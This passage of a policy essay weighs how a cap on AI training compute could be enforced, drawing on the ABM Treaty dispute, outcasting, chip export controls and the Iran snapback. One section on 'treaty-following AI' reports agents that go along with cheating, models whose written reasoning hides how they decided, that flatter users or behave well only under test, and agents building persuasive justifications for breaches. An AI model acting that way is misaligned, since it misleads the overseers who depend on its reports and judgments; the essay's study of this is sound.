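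A loss of 0.7 would be enough to prevent cheating without any inspectors if the violator always suffered it. If a violator that succeeded could escape the loss, the same loss would reduce the required chance of discovery only from 32 to 24 percent. Even that reduction assumes the government counts the whole loss, which the leader in Brewster's example, with two years left in office, would not do.

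Other states would also struggle to punish the violator. Brewster notes that excluding a country from climate agreements because it broke one would do more harm to the climate than the original breach. An AI treaty has the same problem, because the country that had just trained a dangerous model is the one the others would most need to bring back under the cap.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that the penalty may be larger, because breaking a security commitment makes a state look threatening as well as unreliable, and other states may rearm or form alliances against it. If a country were caught in the early stages of a secret AI programme, its neighbours might start sharing chips and intelligence with its rival. This could deter a government that expected a long contest, but one that expected to win within a few months might reasonably think that any alliance would come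 too late.

Reputation should matter more for lesser duties, such as reporting accidents or declaring chip purchases, because a state gains little by neglecting them and its partners have many chances to notice. It should also matter more to countries that host data centres for foreign companies, since they have no realistic hope of a decisive lead and would lose business if customers and inspectors stopped trusting them.

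## How treaty rules become domestic law and habit

Reciprocity and reputation put pressure on a government from outside. A third theory of compliance concerns pressure from inside the state, where legislators, lawyers and officials may insist on keeping a treaty that their own leader wants to escape. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the US State Department's chief lawyer, set out this theory, which he calls transnational legal process, in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997).

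Koh divides the process into three steps. In the first, interaction, somebody challenges what a government is doing, perhaps by suing it or questioning its ministers at a hearing. The challenger can be another state, a campaign group, a company or a member of the government's own parliament. In the second, interpretation, a court, a committee or a legal office has to decide what the rule means in this case. In the third, internalization, that interpretation becomes part of the state's own law, bureaucracy and habits. Legislators may write it into a statute, or a ministry may add it to the checklist for approving projects. Later officials then follow the rule without anyone having to win the argument again.

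Koh thinks the other theories neglect the third step. In enforcement theory, a government weighs gains against losses every time it is tempted to break a treaty, even if it has long complied. Chayes and Chayes come closer, since they observe that officials follow a treaty by default and are influenced by norms. But most of the persuasion they describe takes place between governments, and Koh wants to know how a rule that one ministry accepts comes to bind other ministries and the next president. A government that complies only because of a threat can stop as soon as the threat weakens, but if the rule is part of its own law, it has to change the law first, usually in public.

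### The dispute over the ABM Treaty

One of Koh's main examples began in March 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. The ABM Treaty prohibited a nationwide defence and the development and testing of space-based systems. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test systems that used new technologies. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had reached this conclusion from the classified negotiating record. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the new reading was legally correct and would make it faster and cheaper to investigate the technologies.

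America's NATO allies objected, and eight days after the interview Secretary of State George Shultz offered them a compromise. He said the administration considered the broad reading justified but would keep its programme within the traditional one. This was only a statement of policy, so the president could change it at any time.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, contradicted Sofaer by testifying for the traditional reading, as did other members of his team. The one notable exception was Paul Nitze, who worked for Reagan and had also supported the traditional reading until that October. William Sims, a lawyer in Sofaer's office, resigned over the issue and also testified.

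Senators then turned these objections into law, as Joseph Biden and John Ritch describe in *The Treaty Power*. Both took part, Biden as a senator and Ritch as a committee aide, and they do not try to be neutral. Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin demanded the negotiating record, and in 1987 Nunn published a detailed study rejecting Sofaer's account of it. Sofaer had also claimed that the Senate heard the broad reading before it approved the treaty in 1972. He later withdrew this claim and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff.

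The administration's fallback argument was that a president need not follow what an earlier administration had told the Senate about a treaty, unless the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it. Biden and Ritch reply that hardly any statement could pass this test. Senators seldom debate points on which everyone agrees, so under this test a president could have reinterpreted exactly those points.

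Congress responded in the 1987 defence bill by using its control of spending to block any missile defence test that only the broad reading would allow. The Senate also used its power to consent to treaties. In May 1988 it voted 72 to 27 to make its consent to the INF Treaty conditional on presidents interpreting that treaty as the administration and the Senate had understood it at the time. The condition formally applied only to the INF Treaty, but its supporters based it on the Constitution so that the principle would also cover the ABM Treaty. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading.

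### Internalized law or ordinary politics

The treaty did constrain the programme. Even a hostile account, the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, says that its limits on testing severely hampered Reagan's plans. But respect for law may not be the main reason Congress upheld those limits, since many members doubted that missile defence would work or thought it dangerous. Reagan asked for $5.8 billion for the programme in the 1988 budget, but the Senate approved $4.5 billion and the House $3.12 billion. Because Congress wanted a smaller programme, it had good reason to prefer the stricter reading of the treaty.

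The senators were also defending their own power. Supporters of the condition opposed mentioning international law in it, and the Senate rejected two amendments that would have done so. The supporters feared that a president could use such wording to place a supposed international duty above what the Senate had been told. They were therefore enforcing the Senate's constitutional role in making treaties, and the agreement with the Soviet Union benefited as a result.

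Koh could answer that this is internalization, since an international rule is safest when a domestic institution has its own reasons to defend it. That is fair, but it makes his theory hard to distinguish from one based on interests. The votes are some evidence that the legal argument mattered, because several Republican leaders, including Robert Dole, supported the condition even though it rebuked a popular president of their own party. But they did so only after a colleague had proposed an addition to make their support politically easier, and after the administration had apparently stopped resisting.

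### How a state can lose a rule again

In the 1990s, opponents of the ABM Treaty used the same powers its defenders had used. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty*, Congress required that any amendment go through the full treaty-making process and restricted spending on an agreement defining which defences the treaty allowed. In May 1999 the U.S. Senate held a hearing on whether the treaty still served American objectives.

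President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later (Ackerman 2002). Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the president could not withdraw alone. The Arms Control Association reports that a federal judge dismissed the case. He ruled that the members had suffered no personal injury, and that withdrawal was a political question as long as Congress had not asserted itself.

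Thirty years of practice did not keep the United States in the treaty, but they may have affected how it left. It gave the notice the treaty required, whereas a government that had kept Sofaer's reading could have tested first and argued later that the treaty allowed it. Such notice would be valuable under an AI treaty because it would give a rival six months to prepare for a withdrawal, while a secret breakout would give no warning.

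Koh's process also needs institutions that can block the executive. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature, court or newspaper that could have stopped the Krasnoyarsk radar. Such institutions can also block international rules. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down a European measure that carried out United Nations sanctions against a man suspected of financing terrorism, because he had not been given a fair chance to defend himself.

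Domestic opponents of compliance organise too. Suppose the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of the total effort by both sides. If each side puts in 10 units, the chance is 50 percent. If an international ruling leads supporters to double their effort, the chance rises to 67 percent, but it falls back to 50 percent if opponents do the same. If supporters start with 1 unit against 19, doubling their effort only raises the chance from 5 to about 10 percent. In Kenya, the International Criminal Court charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over violence after the 2007 election, in which they had been on opposite sides. They formed an alliance and won the 2013 election.

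Shaffer (2010), in *Transnational Legal Process and State Change*, lists the extent of the change at stake among the domestic conditions that matter. A rule that would cost AI companies billions of dollars should provoke far more resistance than a duty to report accidents, so the deepest rules will probably be the hardest to internalize.

### Who could carry an AI treaty into practice

In the United States, a cap on training compute would need a federal statute to bind companies, an agency to license large training runs, and funding from Congress. The Commerce Department already licenses exports of advanced chips, so it has some relevant experience. States have gone further in regulating developers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover certain risks from the conduct of AI models themselves. The New York law takes effect in January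 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws give companies a reason to employ people who check models against legal rules and report to a regulator, though neither law limits training.

Complying with a treaty would become a habit mainly inside AI companies. If engineers couldn't start a large training run until the safety staff had signed a form, they might soon treat the treaty's limits as a normal part of the job. But internal reviewers can also find ways to approve everything, as the Defense Department's legal unit did under the ABM Treaty when it concluded that none of the items it reviewed counted as a "component".

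In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can ratify a treaty, the Cyberspace Administration already reviews many AI services before the public can use them, and other ministries oversee data centres and electricity. All of them answer to the Communist Party's leadership, which could implement a cap quickly and without lawsuits, and could drop it just as quickly without legislative hearings. Foreign governments would therefore learn less from a Chinese statute than from an American one about how each government would act under pressure.

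Professional norms could encourage compliance in both countries, since researchers read the same papers and care about their standing with colleagues. If most of them thought it disgraceful to work on an uninspected training run, a secret project would struggle to hire. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because its scientists kept working despite a treaty ban. Researchers who believed the other side was cheating might even see secret work as a duty.

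Treaty rules take time to become domestic law and habit. American officials had worked with the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty for 13 years before anyone challenged it, and the Senate then took 31 months to pass its condition. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about 36-fold in that time. Only Shultz's compromise came fast enough for a dispute about AI. Negotiators could copy it by requiring every party to follow the stricter reading of a disputed rule until they settle the dispute. Governments could also start licensing training runs before a treaty exists, so that the officials and routines are already in place when it takes effect.

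### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI could also weaken internalization by replacing the people it depends on. An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse, leak it to a newspaper or resign, as Sims did. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn in *Treaty-Following AI* that an AI agent loyal only to its government would probably do none of these things. They cite experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated tasks to AI agents, and in which AI agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Other states would also struggle to tell whether a government had ordered a violation or its AI agents had committed one on their own.

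One proposal is for states to build AI agents that carry out instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The idea comes from earlier work on "law-following AI" in domestic law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces that work to the legal principle that people who act on someone else's behalf must still obey the law.

Suppose an agent managing a government data centre receives an order to train a model in three stages, each under the treaty's cap. Before acting, it would check whether the order raised a treaty issue, find the relevant clause and work through the plausible readings. If the clause were unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the order was a breach, say 70 percent, and compare this with the legal risk the parties had agreed to accept, say 5 percent. In this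 case it would refuse and perhaps suggest a smaller run.

Maas and Olasunkanmi say that current agents are probably still too brittle and unreliable for this. One problem is legal skill. AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a 2025 international law competition received average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive analysis weak. A bigger problem is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In one set of tests, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law but had not used that method themselves. A model may also favour the answer its user wants, or behave well only when it detects a test.

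A government might prefer an agent with some of these faults. States already employ lawyers to find the most favourable reading they can defend, and an agent trained to do the same could produce an argument like Sofaer's. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that a sufficiently skilled agent could justify a breach so well that human lawyers would not notice the flaw. A tribunal with authority over the agents' interpretations would help, but governments would have to accept its rulings.

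Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, object to legal definitions that treat a model's text prediction as deliberation, and they include treaty-following AI in their survey. They want regulators to focus on what the surrounding software lets an agent do, such as which tools and databases it can reach. Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal does not depend on agents respecting the law, since they treat the treaty as a technical constraint. But the objection still matters in practice, because an agent without permission to start a run above the cap cannot start one, however badly it interprets the treaty.

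Rivals would also have to verify that every agent and every new version of it still followed the treaty. Inspectors might compare a model with an approved copy, or make agents connect to a certified server that randomly audited their legal judgments. Neither check would reveal an unconstrained agent in a hidden data centre.

The proposal also deals mainly with agents that governments deploy, but private companies train most frontier models and cannot be parties to a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could promise to pass laws requiring companies to use treaty-following agents. In the United States, Congress would have to pass such a law.

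## Shutting violators out of a treaty's benefits

If a state's own legislators, officials and AI agents all fail to stop it from breaking a treaty, other states may still control things it wants. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that international law works mainly through outcasting, which means denying a violator the benefits of cooperation, without physical force. They were answering sceptics who think international law isn't really law because no police force stands behind it. Medieval Iceland had no police either, and ordinary people punished outlaws there, mostly by refusing to deal with them.

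An organisation can exclude violators itself. The World Health Organization, for example, can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay its dues. Hathaway and Shapiro find that outsiders more often do the excluding. The WTO has no tariffs to raise, so it leaves retaliation to the injured country. An AI treaty would probably work the same way, because its secretariat would own no chips or data centres and would have to rely on the states and companies that do.

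### Five choices for negotiators

The simplest form of outcasting is the reciprocity that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows. Hathaway and Shapiro use five questions to distinguish more elaborate forms.

| Question | Example of one answer | Example of the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must other states take part? | No: the UN arms embargo on South Africa was voluntary from 1963 to 1977 | Yes: in 1992 the Security Council ordered every state to impose sanctions on Libya |
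| Must a neutral body rule first? | No: in 1978 the United States put restrictions on French airlines after France turned back an American airline's flight | Yes: a WTO member needs a ruling before it retaliates |
| Do states withhold the same kind of benefit that the violator denied them? | Yes: postal services can stop carrying the mail of a country that blocks theirs | No: a European state that tortures people can lose its membership of the Council of Europe |
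| Must the penalty match the harm? | Yes: countermeasures must be in proportion to the injury | No: Security Council sanctions can go further |
| Can only injured states take part? | Yes: at the WTO, only a country that brought the case can retaliate | No: every member of the postal union can cut off the violator |

The five questions allow 32 combinations, but Hathaway and Shapiro found examples of only eight. They think negotiators choose a combination for practical reasons. If excluding a violator is a burden, the treaty should make it compulsory, or each state will leave it to the others. If exclusion is tempting, as when domestic industries want higher tariffs, a neutral body should first confirm the violation. If the treaty protects something everyone shares, other states should withhold a different benefit from the violator.

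A cap on training compute has all these problems, and the remedies conflict. Cutting off a large customer would cost chipmakers money, but a rival government that wanted the customer to fall behind would welcome it. These interests are a good reason to require a neutral ruling first. But WTO disputes can take years, and in Gan's example the other side has at most 12 months to respond to a breakout.

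### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Negotiators can create a benefit so that they can withhold it from violators. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that damage it, so nobody can deny its protection to a violator. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with states outside the treaty. Its original 1987 text, which UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) publishes, obliged parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those states within a year of the treaty taking effect. The current version, UNEP's *Article 4*, also bans exports to them. Parties must discourage sales to those states of technology for making the chemicals, and must not give new aid or credit for factories there that would produce them.

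Trade in the chemicals thus became a privilege of membership, which the parties can suspend if a member breaks the rules. In Hathaway and Shapiro's terms, this penalty is about as far from simple reciprocity as outcasting gets, because it is compulsory, follows a collective decision, involves every member, withholds a different benefit from the one the violator denied the others, and need not match the harm.

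The ban depends more on a state's behaviour than on its membership. A state outside the protocol can still trade if it has reported its data and the parties find that it fully complies. A member that rejects a later, stricter limit on a chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. Parties may also supply any state with technology that recycles, destroys or replaces the chemicals, because withholding it would cause more damage.

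An AI treaty could copy all three rules. Members would sell chips only to states that let inspectors count them, whether or not those states had joined. A member that refused a tighter cap would lose its supply of chips, while safety research would stay available to everyone. The Montreal Protocol does not prove that this would work, because it also offered developing countries money, and nobody can say how many countries joined because of the trade ban. Scholars also still dispute how much the protocol required of its members.

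### What makes exclusion hurt

Hathaway and Shapiro's cases suggest four conditions for outcasting to deter a violation. First, the violator must value the benefit. Burma had so few ties with other countries by 2011 that they had little left to withhold. Second, other states must be able to deny the benefit to the violator alone. Third, substitutes must be scarce. A country that loses 60 units of imported computing power a year, but can smuggle in 10 and make another 20 at home, is short by only 30.

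Finally, the states that withhold the benefit must not lose more than the target, or they may give up first. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to the United States. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. More than half of its imports came from the United States, so it had far more to lose than the Americans did.

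Outcasting also works better when it doesn't need the violator's cooperation. A supplier can stop deliveries on its own, but a port that orders an unsafe ship to stay relies on the crew to obey, unless it is prepared to use force. Similarly, other countries can refuse to sell a violator new chips, but they can't make it switch off the ones it has. If a country imported all its chips, and its stock would otherwise double every six months, a year without deliveries would leave it with a quarter of the computing power it had expected. It would still have the chips it owned when deliveries stopped, which might be enough to finish the training run that broke the cap.

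The table applies the last three conditions to six benefits that states could withhold under an AI treaty.

| Benefit | Can others deny it to one state? | Substitutes | Who else loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Mostly, despite smuggling | Chinese chips, which are weaker and fewer | Chip companies |
| Chipmaking equipment | Yes, because few companies make it | Very scarce | Equipment makers |
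| Cloud computing | Yes, if providers know who their customers are | Chips at home, or providers in other countries | Providers and the countries that host them |
| Access to AI models | Partly, because users can hide who they are | The violator's own models, or ones that anyone can download | AI companies |
| Safety research | Hardly, once someone publishes it | The violator's own research | Everyone, if the violator's models become more dangerous |
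| Access to markets | Yes | Other markets | Exporters and consumers on both sides |

Cloud computing is the only one of the six benefits whose withdrawal could stop a training run already under way, because the provider keeps the chips and can close the account the same day. Losing chipmaking equipment hurts most in the long run but takes years to have an effect. Loss of market access is the broadest threat, since every large economy depends on exports, but the states imposing it would face higher prices and probably retaliation.

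Chinese developers have benefited a good deal from access to American models, using the models' answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated what would happen if American companies stopped distillation completely. The gap between the best American and Chinese models, which they put at three to six months, could grow to nine. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation more aggressively, and Chinese researchers say the companies' newer models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Companies can therefore withhold some of this benefit without cutting off a whole country. In November, however, the United States repealed its export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it would probably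 need a new rule to keep the models themselves from a treaty violator.

### What chip controls have done to China

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China come closest to testing these conditions. The restrictions began in 2022 and became stricter, but in January 2026 the government began considering individual applications to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

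The restrictions on chipmaking equipment seem to have had a large effect. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip is also about seven times slower than Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's output this year will provide around 25 times as much computing power. Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can, because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Somala and Bye don't expect China to have its own such machines until after 2030, and think Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until then.

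The difference shows up in data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, estimated from these how much power the buildings could use, and then worked out how many chips that would run. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

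We can't tell from these figures what China would have without the controls. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies might have built larger data centres but bought fewer chips from Huawei. The controls also held back Chinese AI less than the hardware gap suggests, since the DeepSeek researchers estimate that the best Chinese models are only three to six months behind.

One reason is that Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy. In October the Russian trade site ServerNews cited an estimate from the *South China Morning Post* that foreign cloud services were giving China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. That is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. It is also roughly equal to Huawei's entire output for the year, if each Huawei chip is worth between half and three-quarters of an H100. Moonshot AI, which trained its Kimi K3 model this summer, got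 most of its access to Nvidia chips from data centres outside China, according to Parekh.

The United States tried to close this route on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence, but the rule has already had some effect. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for computing power in Indonesia.

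### Withholding benefits before there is a treaty

Export controls use the same means as outcasting, but they are not outcasting in the strict sense, because they don't enforce an agreement that China has broken. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners, it listed what Libya had to do, and it lifted the sanctions after Libya surrendered the suspects and took other steps. China has no such list, and capping its training runs would not entitle it to more chips. BIS (2026), the American export control agency, says the November rule is meant to protect national security and to stop foreign data centres from being used to get round existing restrictions.

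The export controls make it harder to use chips to enforce a treaty later, because the United States cannot threaten to take away what it already withholds. It could promise to resume sales if China signed, but as long as the controls are meant to keep China behind, that offer would mean giving up their aim. The offer would be valuable to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

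Such a large reward could also make the treaty harder to keep. In Gan's model, extra computing power lets the follower catch up faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond. Renting China computing power in inspected data centres abroad would be safer than selling it chips, because suppliers could cut off access after a violation. But the November rule restricts this kind of access. Chinese leaders might not want it anyway, since their companies would depend on computing power that a rival could cut off.

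The longer the controls last, the more reason China has to develop substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites analysts who expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. American restrictions are only part of the cause, because the Chinese government has also told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad and is pushing domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 percent of demand. It seems willing to accept worse chips for now so that it becomes less vulnerable to threats.

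Substitution is slow, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each unit of memory over that period. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train models on these chips, but at a higher cost, and they prefer Western chips when they can get them. American chips will therefore probably remain useful to offer China until about 2030, if the Chinese government still wants them.

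### Small states and great powers

Most countries could not replace American chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, so a small state that lost its American supply could not simply turn to China. The November rule shows how exposed such states are, since it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Officials worry that the chips will end up in Chinese hands. If one of these countries broke an AI treaty by hosting a secret training run, its suppliers could stop the growth of its data centre industry within weeks.

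If China broke the cap, the countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies could be asked to exclude them. These countries would lose some of their best customers, while every member of the treaty shared the benefit. Hathaway and Shapiro would make their participation compulsory. That might not be enough unless the other members made up some of the lost income, since these countries would otherwise be tempted not to check who their data centres' customers really are.

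China is harder to exclude. It can make chips and already has many, so a cut-off would slow it down without stopping it. The United States would be harder still, because it designs the leading chips, though it depends on Taiwan to manufacture most of them and on the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography machines. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold more from the United States than anyone can withhold from China. But both rely on American military support, which puts them in much the same position as Antigua. Chinese negotiators would notice this, and would have little reason to accept a penalty that the United States could impose on China without risking the same in return.

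## Automatic return of sanctions: the Iran nuclear deal

States that can shut out a violator still have to agree to do it. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto with a snapback rule, under which the lifted UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite opposition from Russia and China, which say they are not bound by them.

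### The bargain

The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reported it for breaking its inspection agreement. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent purity, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, to keep only a small stock of it, and to let inspectors check its compliance. In return, the other parties promised to lift all UN sanctions, along with national ones related to the nuclear programme.

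The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The Council's earlier sanctions resolutions would end once the IAEA had reported on Iran's first steps. Some restrictions would last longer, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). The arms embargo would last five more years and the limits on missile transfers eight. To sell Iran goods with a possible nuclear use, a country needed approval from a UN body in which the United States had a veto. The whole resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme.

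### How the rule worked

A government that thought another party was breaking the deal first complained to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. A three-person advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period, after which the Commission had five days to reconsider. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) notes that the ministers could extend their stage by consensus. If the complaining government was still dissatisfied, it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or both.

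The notice started a 30-day clock, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions came back.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief |
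| What the resolution needs to pass | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| Effect of a single veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of doing nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The Western governments wanted snapback because they feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. If UN sanctions would cost a country 10 units a year, and a resolution imposing them had a one-in-five chance of escaping a veto, a government thinking of cheating would expect to lose 2 units a year. Under snapback, one determined permanent member can bring the sanctions back, so the same penalty is far more credible and the expected loss rises to 10 units.

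Under the deal, a government could suspend part of its own commitments, but the UN sanctions could only return all together, whether Iran had slightly exceeded a limit or built a secret factory. A penalty that large is hard to use against a small violation, so Iran could expect to get away with breaking the deal in small steps.

The rule also gave Iran no way to penalize the United States or the other parties if they defaulted. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and stop complying, but taking its complaint all the way to the Security Council would have brought back the sanctions on Iran itself.

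### Seven years of breaches and threats

The United States broke the deal first, in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from it and reimposed American sanctions even though, as Davenport notes, Iran was complying. The sanctions were broad enough to end nearly all the business with Iran that the deal permitted, including business by companies from other countries.

Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it began to exceed them in steps, and it eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the Europeans took the matter to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, but extended the talks nine days later and again, indefinitely, on 4 February. Iran also lodged a complaint. Crowell & Moring's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* observes that at that point no party had completed the process.

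In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback to stop the UN arms embargo from expiring. The Council's president refused to act on the notice because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and most other members agreed. Talks under President Biden on reviving the deal collapsed in 2022.

The Europeans' right to use snapback would expire with the resolution in October 2025. They wanted to finish the snapback process before that month because Russia would then take over the Council's presidency. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The Europeans offered to extend the resolution for six months if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

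In their notice of 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wrote that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, and that nobody could account for the several hundred kilograms enriched to 60 percent. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but the agreement set no deadlines. The Security Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same count a week later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions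 returned on the night of 27–28 September.

The rule therefore worked as intended, but the threat of snapback had not kept Iran within the limits for the previous six years. One reason is that American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage, so Davenport expected the return of UN sanctions to have little effect. In the invented example, if another country's sanctions have already cost the violator 7 of the 10 units, snapback can take only the remaining 3. If the violator does 60 percent of its remaining trade with countries that ignore the restored sanctions, it loses only 1.2 units.

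Iran complied while it was receiving sanctions relief that it could lose. It stopped complying after that relief had gone, even though the threat of sanctions returning remained. The enforcement school could cite this as support, since a penalty deters only if the violator still has something to lose. The managerial school could answer that the deal broke down because another party withdrew while Iran was complying, and no penalty on Iran could have repaired that.

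### The case against the European notice

Russia set out its objections before the Europeans acted. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, argued that a government may notify the Council only after completing every stage of the dispute process, and that the Europeans had not done so. According to the letter, the Joint Commission had never decided to start that process, and the parties had not agreed on basic points such as when the countdown began, whether it ran in calendar or working days, and how a dispute moved from one stage to the next.

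Russia also argued that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement that it is breaking. The Europeans had gone along with American sanctions, and in October 2023 they had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. Iran's foreign minister went further and said the three governments had forfeited their status as participants. Russia and Iran described Iran's own breaches as a lawful response to the American withdrawal, since the deal let a party with an unresolved complaint stop meeting its commitments.

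Britain replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believed was significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. France said Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. The Europeans said they had kept their sanctions in 2023 because Iran was already violating the deal.

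The British reading fits the resolution's paragraph on snapback, while the Russian reading fits the order of steps in the deal, where the notice comes last. The Europeans had paused the dispute process in 2020 and never went through its later stages. But on Russia's argument, the Joint Commission has to agree before a dispute can begin, so Iran or Russia could stop it there. That would recreate in the Commission the veto that the negotiators removed from the Council.

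The complaint about American and European conduct is harder to dismiss. Iran had been complying when it lost most of the benefits the deal had promised, and the resolution did not specify whether breaches committed in response counted as "significant non-performance". It left that judgement to the complaining government and named no court to review it. This allowed sanctions to return quickly, but it also let Russia and China call their return illegal without any tribunal having ruled against them.

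### Restored sanctions, no working committee

The two sides have since acted on opposite views of the law. Russia, China and Iran say that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025 and that all UN sanctions ended with it. Most other Council members say that the old sanctions are in force, along with the committee that oversees them and its panel of expert investigators. An analyst at an American think tank told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback a success only if the Western governments recreated that panel.

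In its first six months the sanctions committee held no meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It received nine requests to exempt money from the asset freeze, and each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The committee had no chair because the Council could not agree on one. In April 2026 the two countries apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

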